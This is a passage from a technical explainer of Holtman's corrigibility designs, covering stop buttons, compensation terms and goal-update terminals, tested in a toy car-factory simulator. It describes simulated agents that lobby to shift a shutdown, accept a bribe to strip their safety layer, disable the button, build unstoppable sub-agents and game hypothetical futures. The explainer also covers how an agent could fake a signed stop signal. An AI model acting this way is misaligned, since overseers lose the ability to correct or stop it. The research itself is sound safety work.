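$$V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + \underbrace{V(R'_N, R'_N x) - V(R_S, R_S x)}_{f_c} = V(R'_N, R'_N x)$$

The $R_S$ terms cancel, so at the moment of the press, the agent assigns its future exactly the same value as an $R'_N$ agent would in the same state. In the example, that value is 38.

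Before a press, the agent's calculation branches into many possible futures. On each branch, the first case of $R$ applies until somebody presses the button, so all the rewards up to that point come from $R'_N$. If somebody presses it, the branch ends with the value of the state just after the press, which the last equation lets us replace with the value of that state for an $R'_N$ agent. Branches without a press need no replacement. The result is the formula that an $R'_N$ agent would use, so the two agents take the same action.

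In the 2015 design, the agent maximized a value conditional on nobody pressing the button. The value in the 2019 design covers all branches, with and without a press, each weighted by its actual probability.

When several actions are equally good, Holtman's agents choose among them by a fixed rule. If they chose at random, two agents with identical calculations could act differently. The rule could be, for example, to take the shortest sequence of commands and, if several are equally short, the first of those in alphabetical order.

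The theorem compares the agent with an $R'_N$ agent, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it never lobbies. In the toy factory the two are equivalent, because a press makes no difference to an agent that still collects 2 for each petrol car. But suppose that after the press people would block the factory gates to any petrol car, whatever the agent's goal. An $R'_N$ agent would then do best by building electric cars, which would earn it 19 over the last two steps. The compensation would be 19 − 19 = 0, so the agent would have the same reason to lobby as if it had no safety layer. In the revised paper, Holtman acknowledges that an agent can meet all of his formal requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

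The proof directly establishes two of the five requirements from 2015, that the agent stops after its button is pressed and that it otherwise pursues its normal goal. For the other three, Holtman relies on further arguments about how engineers build the agent and its button, and about the agent's incentives when it creates other agents.

### Three assumptions

Holtman states the assumptions as formulas. In words, they are:

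1. Whether its core holds $R$, $R'_N$ or $R_S$, the agent always chooses an action that is certain to leave the function unaltered. If something else in the world threatens to alter it, the action also prevents that.
2. Each reward function gives a step the same score regardless of which of the three functions is in the core.
3. The rest of the world responds to an action in the same way regardless of which of the three functions is in the core.

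The second condition is easy to satisfy, and all the functions in the paper meet it. For instance, a function that counts cars can be defined without reference to the agent's own code.

The third assumption can hold only approximately, because a reward function in a real machine is a physical pattern in its hardware, and a sensitive enough instrument could distinguish between such patterns. Holtman considers this a minor obstacle in practice, since engineers could shield the core and add noise outside it. But he found that an agent could exploit a world where the assumption fails, so in an appendix he gives a modified correction term whose proof relies only on a version of the first assumption.

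He sees no way to avoid that assumption. It fails in any world that contains a force strong enough to change the agent's reward function despite the agent's resistance. Whether it holds for a real agent would depend on how robustly engineers build the machine, and partly on the society around it.

The proof does not require the agent to have perfect foresight, although the simulated agent has it. The proof still holds if the true probabilities $p$ are replaced with the agent's own estimates, which may improve as it learns, as long as these estimates are consistent enough with each other. The agent then acts like an $R'_N$ agent with the same estimates, including any mistakes in them. However, Holtman warns that a powerful agent with an imperfect model of the world needs some discount for uncertainty, because otherwise it will look for actions that seem excellent only because its predictions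 about them are wrong.

The model also assumes that the agent's sensors are accurate. A function that counts new petrol cars, for example, counts them correctly, so the agent cannot raise its score by building something that the sensors would wrongly register as a car. Holtman recognizes this kind of deception as an important safety problem but leaves it out of the paper.

### Why the agent protects its shutdown goal

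The first assumption would be of little use if the agent had an incentive to remove part of its own reward function. The 2015 agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behavior. Holtman therefore proved separately that his agent has an incentive to keep $R_S$ intact, as long as there is some chance that the button will be pressed.

Suppose the three-step agent can rewrite $R_S$ before the first step so that petrol cars earn 2 even after a press, and people will press the button after the first step. The rewritten agent would keep building petrol cars, which earn −20 and −18 under the original $R_S$ as seen from the press, a total of −38. The compensation is still 38 − 19 = 19, because the second term of $f_c$ is the value that an agent with the *original* $R_S$ would achieve. From the press onward, the rewritten agent is worth −38 + 19 = −19 by the original reward function, while an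 unmodified agent is worth 19 + 19 = 38. Seen from the start, the rewrite lowers the total from 54.2 to 20 − 17.1 = 2.9, so the agent rejects it.

If the term subtracted what the rewritten agent actually achieves, as the 2015 term does, the compensation would rise to 38 + 38 = 76, and the agent would have no incentive to avoid the rewrite.

The incentive to avoid the rewrite shrinks as a press becomes less likely. If the chance of a press is 1%, the rewrite lowers the expected total by only about half a unit, so a one-unit benefit elsewhere would outweigh the loss. Holtman's proof compares two actions that are equal in everything except the rewrite, so any difference is enough to decide between them.

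He also tested the incentive in the simulator. In the third step, the agent could change one number in its reward function while building as many cars as usual. It accepted some of the changes as readily as it rejected them:

| Number that the agent can change | Indifferent to these new values | Refuses these new values |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for electric cars before the press (now 1) | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2, 2.5, 3 |
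| Reward for petrol cars after the press (now −2) | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 |

The agent is indifferent to a change that leaves its future actions the same. As long as an electric car earns less than 2 before the button press, the agent will still build petrol cars, so the exact number doesn't matter. At exactly 2, the two kinds of car are tied. The simulator assumes that an agent facing a tie may take the option that is worse by its original function, so the present agent refuses a change to 2.

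A real agent could therefore let its reward function drift through a series of harmless rewrites. To keep the proofs manageable, Holtman required the agent in the theorem to choose, among equally good actions, one that leaves the reward function unchanged, if there is one.

### The 2015 design in the simulator

Holtman also ran the 2015 compensation term in his simulated factory, mainly to test the simulator. Soares and colleagues had already described how their term should fail, so if the simulated agents failed in the same way, it would be some evidence that the program was correct and that the toy world was rich enough to bring out unwanted behavior.

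Holtman first had to adapt the older term, because the 2015 model has two actions with one observation between them, while the factory runs for 25 steps. Holtman treated the old model's first action as the agent's last action before the button press. From the state before that action, the adapted term compares the expected value of $R_N$ given that nobody presses the button next with the expected value of $R_S$ given that somebody does.

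The simulated agent often knows for certain that people will press the button in the next step. The expected value given that nobody presses it is then undefined, because that case has probability zero. Holtman's simulator sets any such value to zero, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The agent lobbied for a later press at every level of power he tried.

This part of the test is only weak evidence about the original design, because Soares and colleagues assumed that the agent is uncertain whether the button will be pressed, and for such an agent the term has a definite value. The result does show that the term does not work for an agent that predicts people perfectly. No other constant in place of the zero would have produced the right balance either.

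Holtman then dropped both conditions, so the term no longer refers to whether anybody presses. The new version worked at lobbying powers of 0.2 and 0.5, but at 1 and above the agent lobbied for an *earlier* press. This happens because the calculation goes back one step and so counts the last step before the press twice. If the agent spent this step lobbying, it built nine petrol cars, which are worth 18 under $R_N$ and −18 under $R_S$. Subtracting one from the other adds an unintended bonus of 36 to the compensation. Later rewards count for less, so the bonus is worth more the sooner it comes. Each step of waiting takes up to a tenth off its value, or 3.6, while a step of lobbying lowers the reward by 2. By this rough estimate, lobbying is worthwhile if it brings the press forward by a whole step, but not by only half a step.

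The term $f_c$ starts from the state right after the press, so it requires no expectation about a case the agent knows to be impossible, and it doesn't count any step twice.

The most informative comparison uses the gamble from the 2015 paper, in which the agent builds an arm that presses the button if the agent loses. Holtman switched off lobbying and let the agent take one such gamble in the third step. The agent builds 20 petrol cars instead of ten if it wins, and none if it loses. Building the arm takes no resources.

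| Chance of winning | No compensation | Both versions of the 2015 term | $f_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.4 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.5 | Declines | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Declines | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The 2015 term has a definite value here because the agent does not know whether it will win. As Soares and colleagues predicted, the agent gambles even at odds of 0.3, because the term compensates it after a loss as if it had won.

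The agent without compensation is more cautious than the odds alone would justify. Ten petrol cars earn 20, and a win earns 40, so an even chance would be fair if nothing else were at stake. But if the agent loses, the button goes down three steps early, and it has to build electric cars in steps 4 to 6. This loses it 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 24.39, as valued in step 3. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning, $p$, satisfies

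$$40p - 24.39(1-p) > 20$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 0.69. This agrees with the simulation, in which the agent declined at 0.6 and gambled at 0.7.

With $f_c$, the agent considers only the 40 and the 20. If it loses, the compensation makes up for the early switch to electric cars but not for the cars it failed to build in step 3, because that step was already over when the arm pressed the button. Soares and colleagues had hoped to get this valuation by asking what would have happened without the press. Holtman instead moves the starting point of the calculation to the other side of the press, so the agent doesn't have to imagine a different past.

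This doesn't entirely solve the problem of the arm. The agent may gamble at even odds and will gamble at better odds, and in the simulation it has to build the arm to do so. It therefore sometimes causes a button press, which the third requirement of 2015 forbids. Holtman fixes this by making the arm use up resources and assuming that the agent can also gamble without it. If the arm uses up the resources for one petrol car, the agent does better by 2 if it doesn't build the arm.

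## 2019 to 2020: Where the correction layer breaks or has side effects

The proof for the compensated agent holds in worlds where the agent can keep its reward function intact and where nothing reacts to which function its compute core contains. Holtman also used the car factory simulator to test the agent in other worlds, and he found unwanted behavior even in some worlds that the proof covers. In these runs, as before, people press the button after the sixth step unless somebody interferes, and until then each new petrol car gives the agent a reward of 2.

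### A weasel and a bribe

Holtman uses the example of an "Unstoppable Weasel" to show what can happen when an agent cannot keep its reward function intact. The weasel gets into the compute core and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. The agent cannot stop it, so no agent design is corrigible in that world.

The Bribal Cat appears just before the third step and offers the agent new petrol cars if it replaces the compensation term $f_c$ with zero. At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refuses 4 cars and accepts 6. Without the compensation term, it then lobbies people to postpone the button press, as an agent that never had the safety layer would.

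The agent accepts so few cars because the compensation works. It judges the offer by its current reward function, under which a late press is worth no more than an early one. It therefore doesn't count its future resistance to the press as a loss, only the cars it will fail to build while it lobbies. Over six steps of lobbying, each with one petrol car fewer, it loses about 8.4 units as valued in the third step. Four cars from the Cat are worth 8 units, which doesn't cover that loss, but six are worth 12, which does.

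The agent also foresees the offer, and in some runs it starts lobbying before the Cat arrives. With a lobbying power of 1.5 and a bribe of 6 cars, it spent the first two steps lobbying for an earlier button press and took the bribe in the third. People then pressed the button at once, which left the altered agent no time to waste cars on lobbying. Holtman finds it encouraging that an agent expecting to lose its reward function tries to limit the damage by that function's measure. In this case, though, limiting the damage meant manipulating people, and he leaves open whether a clever attacker could exploit the same incentive to cause especially serious harm.

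Designers can raise the minimum number of cars the agent will accept by subtracting 10,000 units whenever the reward function in the core changes from one step to the next. The agent then refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. But a large penalty also makes the agent vulnerable to threats. Somebody could threaten to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over 2 cars. The cars are worth 4 units, so the agent should hand them over even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 2,000 chance that the threat is real, because the expected penalty is then 5 units. The agent would also devote a lot of resources to protecting its core from very unlikely events, such as a giant meteorite impact. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives the same warning about very high penalties for tampering with the core, and adds that the defenses an agent builds in response might endanger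 bystanders.

Designers could also reward the agent for raising the alarm when it calculates that it will probably lose its reward function. Holtman expects a capable agent to call for help even without such a reward, if this made an attack less likely to succeed. That seems right for the Weasel, but an agent that gains from a bribe has no reason to report it unless its reward function gives it one.

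The existing theorem, that two agents take exactly the same actions in every possible future, is also false in these worlds, because one of the agents may lose its reward function. One could try to prove something weaker, such as that the agents act alike until the loss, but Holtman found no established way to reason about such partial equivalence and left the problem open.

### When touching the button costs nothing

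The term $f_c$ cancels what the agent would gain or lose by the change of goal. It doesn't cancel any other effect of pressing the button or taking it apart, a gap that earlier work on compensation had already identified. To find out how much this matters, Holtman let the agent press the button or permanently disable it in the third step while it went on building cars. He varied the number of cars it could build in that step if it did so:

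| Petrol cars built while touching the button | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 9.9 | Leaves the button alone |
| 10 | Is indifferent between leaving it alone, pressing it and disabling it |
| 10.1 | Presses or disables it, with no preference between the two |

Normal output is ten cars, and a gain of a tenth of a car, worth 0.2 units, is enough to make the agent disable the button and then build petrol cars for the rest of the run. The proof doesn't rule this out, because an agent with only the normal goal would take the extra tenth of a car too.

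The remedy is to ensure that touching the button always uses up resources the agent could have put into cars. Holtman thinks this is usually not very difficult, because the compensation leaves the agent so little to gain. He worries most about an attack that leads the agent to disable the button silently, and proposes a design that would make disabling it require a lot of resources. In this design, people run a remote operations center that regularly sends the agent permission to keep using $R_N$, signing each message with a private key the agent does not know. A process inside the compute core checks for these messages and treats their absence as a button press. People can then stop the agent by telling the center to stop sending messages, and a broken connection would also stop it.

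The agent has an incentive to protect the checking process along with the rest of its reward function. To disable this button, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key, then set up a fake center that sends valid messages. Designers could also write a "safety zone" into $R_N$, with a negative reward whenever an object comes too close to the core or the receiver, but the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

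To keep the agent from taking the equipment apart for its materials, Holtman suggests placing the equipment far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of spare parts and scrap metal closer by, so that it always has materials that are easier to get. These measures work only if designers anticipate everything the agent might gain by touching the button. A smart attacker might also create a new incentive to touch it after the agent has started.

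### Building for a future that will not come

The compensated agent invests as if nobody will ever press the button. In one set of runs, it could stop production for one step to raise the factory's output from 10 to 20 petrol cars per step. It made this investment whenever it had the chance before the press, even in the sixth step. In the run where it invested in the sixth step, it gave up ten petrol cars to build equipment, but people then pressed the button and the agent never used the equipment.

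The agent makes this investment even though it predicts the press correctly, because its compensation depends on what an agent with the normal goal would earn after the press. Such an agent would use the improved factory for many steps, so the investment raises the compensation but does not benefit the real factory. Holtman describes this part of $f_c$ as creating a virtual universe in which the agent gets to use what it built.

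The agent also passes up investments that would pay off only after the press. In the third step, it could stop production to improve the electric car line, which normally builds ten cars per step and earns 1 unit for each. It did so if the improved line would build 25 cars per step, but not if it would build 20. Twenty electric cars earn 20 units, the same as ten petrol cars, so the smaller improvement gains nothing unless someone presses the button. But in the eight steps after the press, the ten additional cars per step would be worth about 37 units as valued in the third step. Stopping production loses only 20 units, so an agent that took the press into account would make the investment.

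In 2020, Holtman called this behavior "bureaucratic blindness". A government agency may keep granting subsidies for solar panels until the day a new policy takes effect, even if its staff know that the grants have failed completely. They ignore this knowledge when they process applications because it is not their job to anticipate the change. Companies do something similar when they list cancellation among a project's risks but declare it out of scope. A team that plans this way puts no effort into lobbying upper management to keep the project alive, so management stays in control.

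The comparison makes the design seem less strange and explains why some waste is hard to avoid. If the agent took the expected change into account when investing, it could also have a reason to influence that change. Still, few civil servants would build a new office the day before their agency closes, and Holtman concedes that the agent ignores the coming change too completely in some ways.

### Keeping what the next goal will need

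Blindness is more serious when the agent neglects equipment that people will need after the button press. Holtman added a process that would destroy the factory's ability to build electric cars in step 10. The agent could prevent this in step 3 by building one fewer petrol car. An agent without compensation did so, but the compensated agent did not, because electric cars have no value to it as long as it plans to build petrol cars forever. After the button press, it built electric cars for three steps until the equipment failed, then built nothing for the rest of the run.

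To correct this, Holtman adds a penalty to the normal goal, so that $R'_N = R_N + g_c$, where

$$g_c(rx, sy) = \begin{cases} -10{,}000 & \text{if } V(R_S, R_S x) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At each step, the penalty depends on how much an agent with the post-press goal $R_S$ could earn if it took over in the present state. If that amount is less than the threshold $\tau$, which is 5 in the simulations, the current agent loses 10,000 units.

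$R'_N$ also appears in the first term of the compensation, so the penalty matters even though the equipment fails only in step 10 and the normal goal stops applying after the press in step 6. That term is based on a hypothetical future in which the agent keeps building petrol cars beyond step 10 and incurs the penalty at every step after the equipment fails. Neglecting the equipment would therefore lower the compensation by tens of thousands of units. With $g_c$, the simulated agent gives up the petrol car in the third step and keeps its ability to build electric ones. The size of the penalty does not depend on when people press the button, so it adds no reason to lobby.

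The five requirements from Soares and colleagues did not cover this kind of maintenance, so Holtman added a sixth. The utility function must give the agent an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for its shutdown behavior to be at least minimally successful.

$g_c$ preserves only a minimal capability. With $\tau$ = 5, a line that can build only one electric car per step is good enough, as long as at least seven steps remain. The agent could give up nine tenths of its capacity, and $g_c$ gives it no reason to invest in a better line. Designers also have to know in advance what the agent will need. Holtman later proposed a broader version that adds up penalties for a set of possible future goals, so that a car factory would also keep the flexibility to produce paperclips, for example, but this version protects only the abilities that some goal in the set requires.

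### Machines that keep running

A sub-agent raises the same problem as neglected equipment, because a machine that does not respond to the button does its damage after the press, when the agent's present goal no longer applies. In the simulator, the agent can interrupt production in the third step to build a second assembly line, which is run by a sub-agent and makes only petrol cars. There are two types of sub-agent, which cost the same to build. One stops when the main agent signals it, while the other cannot process the signal and keeps building petrol cars regardless.

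| Correction | Type of sub-agent it builds | When it sends the stop signal | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stoppable | Just before the press | For a later press |
| $f_c$ | Either | After the press | None |
| $f_c$ with $g_c$ | Stoppable | After the press | None |
| 0.9 × $f_c$ | Stoppable | After the press | Some, for a later press |

The agent with only $f_c$ is indifferent between the two types, as the 2015 design would be if a stop function cost nothing. The penalty $g_c$ changes this because the agent could not do well under $R_S$ with an unstoppable line. That line would build ten petrol cars per step, which lose 20 units after the press, while the main line can earn at most 10 with electric cars. The value under $R_S$ is then negative, below the threshold of 5, so the agent avoids building such a line.

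Even the agent with $g_c$ sends the stop signal late. The sub-agent reacts one step after it receives the signal, so the second line builds another ten petrol cars after people have asked for none. The agent without compensation foresees this and sends the signal before the button is pressed. The compensated agent ignores the loss of 20 units until after the press, when it can no longer avoid it. This is a small defect in a car factory, but it would be more serious if the sub-agent were doing something dangerous.

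Instead of adding $g_c$, designers could reduce the compensation to 90% of its full amount. The agent then gives some weight to what happens after the button press when it makes earlier decisions. This is enough to make it choose the stoppable line, but it also gives the agent a weak incentive to lobby. Armstrong had found the same trade-off when he tried subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal.

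None of the agents in the table would avoid an unstoppable sub-agent that makes only engines for petrol cars. The post-press goal $R_S$ deducts points for finished petrol cars but not for engines, so $g_c$ does not account for engines made after the press. The same is true of any sub-agent whose output the shutdown goal does not measure, and designers cannot list every intermediate product that an AGI agent might make.

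Holtman considers several ways to close this gap. He expects most AGI agents to prefer controllable sub-agents anyway, even at some extra cost, because they work in an uncertain world and may need to give their sub-agents new tasks. Society could strengthen this preference by keeping components with a built-in stop function the cheapest on the market. Designers could also penalize the existence of any unstoppable sub-agent, but then they would have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.

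The definitions are difficult because an agent's activities can get mixed up with people's own. Holtman imagines that the agent starts and subsidizes a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which then go into the agent's cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent will probably end the subsidy. It is much less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another one with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point for drawing the boundaries. "Stopping" could then mean reducing simple physical quantities, such as motion, in the parts of the world that the agent owns.

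The claim that the 2019 agent meets the fourth requirement depends on its expected preference for controllable sub-agents, which is the weakest part of the case. An agent with an incentive to reassign its engine maker will keep a means of controlling it, but has no incentive to use that control after the stop button is pressed unless the engine maker interferes with its new goal. The preference is also uncertain. Holtman notes that creating an unstoppable sub-agent can be the winning move in some competitive situations. In 2021, Holtman still described the general problem of stopping every sub-agent in an emergency as unsolved.

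A partial solution is to let people replace the agent's normal goal while it runs, instead of trying to define a complete shutdown in advance. If a particular sub-agent causes harm, they can then write a new goal that refers to it directly. Holtman thinks this should be easier than specifying the safest possible shutdown before switching the agent on.

### Sabotage in a hypothetical future

Holtman discovered the most surprising failure through a gap in the proof. He could not find a way to finish the proof without assuming that the rest of the world responds to an action in the same way whichever reward function is in the core. He then found that an agent could build something that made this assumption false, and that it would gain by doing so.

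The agent can build a detector that reads the reward function in its core and connect it to a device that slows electric car production whenever the function is exactly $R_S$. The device never activates in reality, because the agent's core holds the full function $R$ both before and after the press. But the agent subtracts the second term of $f_c$, which is the value of a hypothetical future in which the core holds $R_S$. The device does operate in that future, which lowers the second term and so raises the compensation, while real production continues as before. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage".

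The earlier three-step factory, with a press after the first step, shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that the agent can build the device in the first step at the cost of one petrol car, and that the device would halve electric car production. The second term then falls from 19 to 9.5:

| | Earned in step 1 | Earned after the press | Compensation | Total, valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
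| No device | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 + 0.9 × 38 = 54.2 |
| Device | 18 | 19 | 28.5 | 18 + 0.9 × 47.5 = 60.75 |

The penalty $g_c$ limits the sabotage but does not prevent it. In this example, a device that stopped electric production completely would push the value under $R_S$ below 5 and trigger the penalty, but one that halves production does not.

In the full simulation, the agent had both $f_c$ and $g_c$, and building the device interrupted car production for a whole step. The agent still built it at every lobbying power Holtman tried, from 0.6 to 1.5. The safety layer is supposed to make the agent indifferent to the press, but the agent also lobbied for an earlier press, because the extra compensation from the layer is worth more the sooner it arrives.

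The first repair is to shield the core and surround it with noise, until the agent would lose more by building any detector than it could gain from using it. A detector cannot get around the shielding by monitoring the agent's actions, because after the button press an agent with $R$ acts exactly like one with $R_S$.

This works against an agent that understands physics perfectly. A less capable agent might have a mistaken theory of physics in which its detector can see through the shielding. It would then build the detector and expect the higher compensation. The detector would not have to work, because the sabotage happens only in the agent's calculation of what would happen. Holtman found it more sensible to change the hypothetical future so that a detector would have nothing to detect.

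His revised term leaves the same function, $R$, in the core in both hypothetical futures and changes only how the agent uses it:

$$f_{cT}(rx) = V^{TN}(R'_N, rx) - V^{TS}(R_S, rx)$$

$TN$ and $TS$ are rules in the agent's definition, not part of the world. Under $TN$, an agent that finds $R$ in its core acts on $R'_N$ instead, and under $TS$ it acts on $R_S$. A detector connected to the core would find $R$ in both futures and in reality, so the device would never operate. In the three-step example, the second term and the compensation both stay at 19. Building the device would lose the agent a petrol car worth 2, lowering the total from 54.2 to 52.2, so the agent doesn't build it.

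With the revised term, the proof needs only one of its three assumptions, namely that the agent and the two hypothetical agents in the formula can always keep $R$ intact. Holtman compares this to a smaller attack surface in computer security, since an attacker has fewer assumptions to break. The Weasel and the Cat both break the remaining assumption, and he had not fully explored how the revised agent behaves when it is broken.

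## 2020 to 2021: From a stop button to a terminal for updating goals

The 2019 button can change the agent's goal only once, to a function that the designers wrote before switching the agent on. The button is little help if that function turns out to be wrong, or if people want to close a loophole in the normal goal and keep the agent working. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman replaced the button with an *input terminal*, through which authorized people can give the agent a new reward function as often as they like. They can use it to close loopholes, assign new tasks or make the agent switch itself off. The terminal could be a device for uploading code, but Holtman also imagines one that accepts spoken corrections, such as an instruction telling a robot not to drive over the cat again.

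### Payload and container

The agent has two reward functions. The *payload reward function* describes its present task, and people can replace it. The *container reward function* sits in the compute core, and designers intend it to stay the same for the agent's lifetime. At each step, the container function calculates the agent's reward using the payload the terminal is currently sending. Because the agent maximizes the container function, it has an incentive to protect that function but not the payload.

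This arrangement alone would be dangerous because the agent would do best to get a payload with enormous rewards into the terminal, either by manipulating people or by uploading it directly. A penalty for manipulation would again leave the agent looking for loopholes, so Holtman instead added a compensation term (his "balancing term") to the container function.

To define it, he splits the state of the world into three parts, written $ipx$. The payload that the terminal is sending now is $i$, the payload it sent one step earlier is $p$, and $x$ is everything else, including people's thoughts and the terminal as a physical object. The container reward function is

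$$R(ipx, i'p'x') = i(x,x') + V_p(ipx) - V_i(ipx)$$

Here $V_p(ipx)$ is the value, measured by $p$, that an agent would obtain from this state onward if $p$ were its goal forever and it ignored the terminal. $V_i(ipx)$ is the same quantity for $i$. As long as nobody changes the payload, $i$ and $p$ are identical and the two values cancel. In the first step after an update, their difference compensates the agent for the change.

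For a single change of goal, this works like the 2019 term, but it also covers any series of updates. The compensation can be negative. In the three-step car factory again, the old normal goal becomes the petrol payload, and the goal after the button press becomes the electric payload.

| Payload in steps 1, 2 and 3 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total, valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, petrol, petrol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 54.2 |
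| Petrol, electric, electric | 20 | 10 + 19 | 10 | 54.2 |
| Petrol, electric, petrol | 20 | 10 + 19 | 20 − 10 | 54.2 |
| Petrol, then 1,000 per petrol car | 20 | 10,000 − 18,962 | 10,000 | 54.2 |

In the last row, the new payload is worth 10,000 + 9,000 = 19,000 from the second step onward, while the old one would have been worth 38. The compensation is therefore 38 − 19,000 = −18,962, so the agent gains nothing by obtaining a more valuable payload.

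Holtman uses a case like the third row, in which people go back to petrol cars despite the risk of global warming, to stress that the layer makes the agent safer without making the world safer. The agent won't prevent this second change, just as it didn't prevent the first.

### Two proved properties

According to the first property, the agent takes the same action in every state as an agent whose payload is the current one and never changes:

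$$\pi_{\text{container}}(ipx) = \pi_i(ipx)$$

This requires only that $p$ always records the previous step's payload, which we can call the *record condition*. The proof uses induction on the number of steps left to show that the agent always values a state at $V_p$, the value under the *previous* payload.

With no steps left, both values are zero. Suppose the claim holds for an agent with $n$ steps left, and consider one with $n+1$. By the record condition, its current $i$ will be the $p$ of the next step, so it values every possible next state at $V_i$. No action can change the compensation in the current step, so the agent picks the action that is best under a permanent $i$. That action is worth $V_i$, and adding the compensation gives $V_i + V_p - V_i = V_p$, so the claim also holds for $n+1$ steps.

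The result also holds for agents that run forever, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. The proof therefore covers a payload with rewards of any finite size, but not infinite rewards. The property also implies the "bureaucratic blindness" of the 2019 agent, which invests as if its goal will never change.

The second property is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Holtman formalizes this by separating the transition probability $P$ into $P^I$, which determines the next payload signal, and $P^X$, which determines the rest of the world. If two worlds have the same $P^X$, the agent takes the same action in the same present state, however their $P^I$ differ. For instance, it acts the same whether a committee it can influence or a random number generator decides on updates.

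This explains why the agent does not lobby in the car factory. In a factory whose terminal does not respond to people's decisions, lobbying would only leave the agent with one fewer petrol car, so it would not lobby. The second property implies that it does not lobby in the ordinary factory either. But the argument only works if lobbying affects nothing except the terminal signal.

### Shielding the signal

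The second property needs the record condition and also a *shielding condition*. For any two pairs of signals, $i_1p_1$ and $i_2p_2$,

$$P^X(x' \mid i_1p_1x, a) = P^X(x' \mid i_2p_2x, a)$$

In words, swapping only the payload inside the compute core would not change how the rest of the world responds to a given action. The 2019 paper made a similar assumption about the reward function in the core. The papers use different numbering, so it is easier to refer to the assumptions by name.

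The shielding condition is hard to put into physical terms. The symbols $i$ and $p$ stand only for the digital copies that the compute core processes. When people enter a new payload, they also leave traces in the terminal's circuits, in their own memories and perhaps in the newspapers, but these traces all belong to $x$ and so don't violate the condition. A detector would violate it by reading the digital copies directly, but not by reading the circuits inside the terminal, even if the circuits and the copies always matched.

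Holtman found this distinction so hard to put into ordinary language that he doubted whether the agent in the model corresponds cleanly to anything people can build. The distinction also limits what indifference can achieve, because the agent is indifferent to the signal but not to the terminal, and may still take the terminal apart for spare parts.

### When people think the terminal has failed

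Holtman then constructed a second toy world in which both properties hold but the agent sometimes lobbies. If the agent keeps building petrol cars after the people in this world have uploaded the electric payload, and further uploads don't help, they conclude that something has broken. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and permanently disable the petrol car machinery, but leave the electric car line intact. The agent can lobby to delay both the update and the attack.

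The attack never happens, because the real agent switches to electric cars as soon as the payload changes. But to compute $V_p$, the agent considers a hypothetical future in which it builds petrol cars for as long as it can, whatever the terminal sends. In that future, people find that their terminal does nothing, and they attack. From then on, the agent can build only electric cars, worth 10 per step under the petrol payload instead of 20. An earlier update makes this hypothetical attack happen sooner, which lowers the compensation and gives the real agent a reason to delay the update.

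| Lobbying power | Before the real update | After the update in the hypothetical future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | No lobbying | People attack within a few steps |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Lobbying for a later update | Lobbying delays the attack for a limited time |
| 1 to 5 | No lobbying | Lobbying can hold off the attack until the end of the run |

The sequences of actions in the simulation suggest why lobbying returns only at middling power. The agent can delay the attack by lobbying before or after the update, and it prefers to lobby after, because discounting makes a car given up later count for less. But people allow only three steps of petrol cars before they attack, and at a power $L$ below 1, each step of lobbying delays the attack by less than one step. Lobbying after the update can therefore extend the three steps only to about $3/(1-L)$, which is 4 steps at a power of 0.3, 6 at 0.5 and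 15 at 0.8. To delay the attack longer, the agent has to start lobbying before the update, in the real world.

A rough calculation shows when lobbying before the update is worthwhile. One step of it loses the agent a petrol car worth 2. At a power of 0.3, that step delays the attack by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 steps in total, counting the further lobbying that the delay makes possible. In each step gained, the agent builds nine petrol cars worth 18 instead of ten electric cars worth 10, so the delay is worth 0.43 × 8 = 3.4. Because these gains are about six steps away, discounting roughly halves them to 1.7, which is less than the 2 lost. At a power of 0.4, the same calculation gives 5.3 before discounting and about 2.7 after it, so the agent lobbies. At a power of 1 or more, lobbying after the update gains time at least as fast as it uses it, so the agent can wait until the update and gains nothing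 by starting earlier.

The first property holds here because an agent with a permanent petrol payload would lobby in the same way, since people would attack it too. The second holds because the attack depends on what people do at the terminal and what they see afterward, both of which belong to $x$. The agent would lobby even if something else controlled the signal. It gains by delaying when people begin to suspect a fault, but gains nothing by influencing the signal itself.

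Holtman finds it encouraging that the layer suppresses lobbying more reliably as the agent becomes more powerful. But the powerful agent refrains from manipulating people before the update only because it calculates that it could manipulate them afterward. If lobbying worked better before an update than after it, even a powerful agent might have an incentive to lobby.

Holtman looked for better compensation terms but was unsure whether any term could remove the remaining incentive in all real cases. Nobody can build a sensor that detects every kind of manipulation. Designers could penalize specific acts that a camera can recognize, such as a robot restraining somebody on the way to the terminal, but the penalty would cover only those acts. The layer has the advantage of needing only signals that engineers can easily provide.

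### Adding a learning system

The agent in these proofs knows the true transition probabilities of its world. A real agent would have to learn them, and Holtman designed a version that does. It is *model-based*, meaning it learns to predict how the world responds to its actions and plans with those predictions. *Model-free* learners such as Q-learning learn directly which actions bring the most reward. A Q-learning agent that starts with random estimates is unlikely to have the second property at first.

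At each step, Holtman's agent does the following:

1. It receives the signals $i$ and $p$ and a set of sensor readings.
2. It updates $X$, its estimate of the rest of the world. The estimate consists of probability distributions for quantities such as the position of a robot's gripper. When no sensor points at the gripper, its distribution may widen.
3. A machine learning system fits a predictor to the record of earlier steps.
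4. The agent uses this predictor to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the best first action, and then repeats the process.

The finite planning horizon lets the agent finish the calculation, and the agent computes the compensation over the same number of steps. The payload now depends on the agent's estimates instead of the facts. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it has built ten petrol cars and a 20% chance that it has built nine, its estimate is 9.8 cars, and the petrol payload gives it 2 × 9.8 = 19.6.

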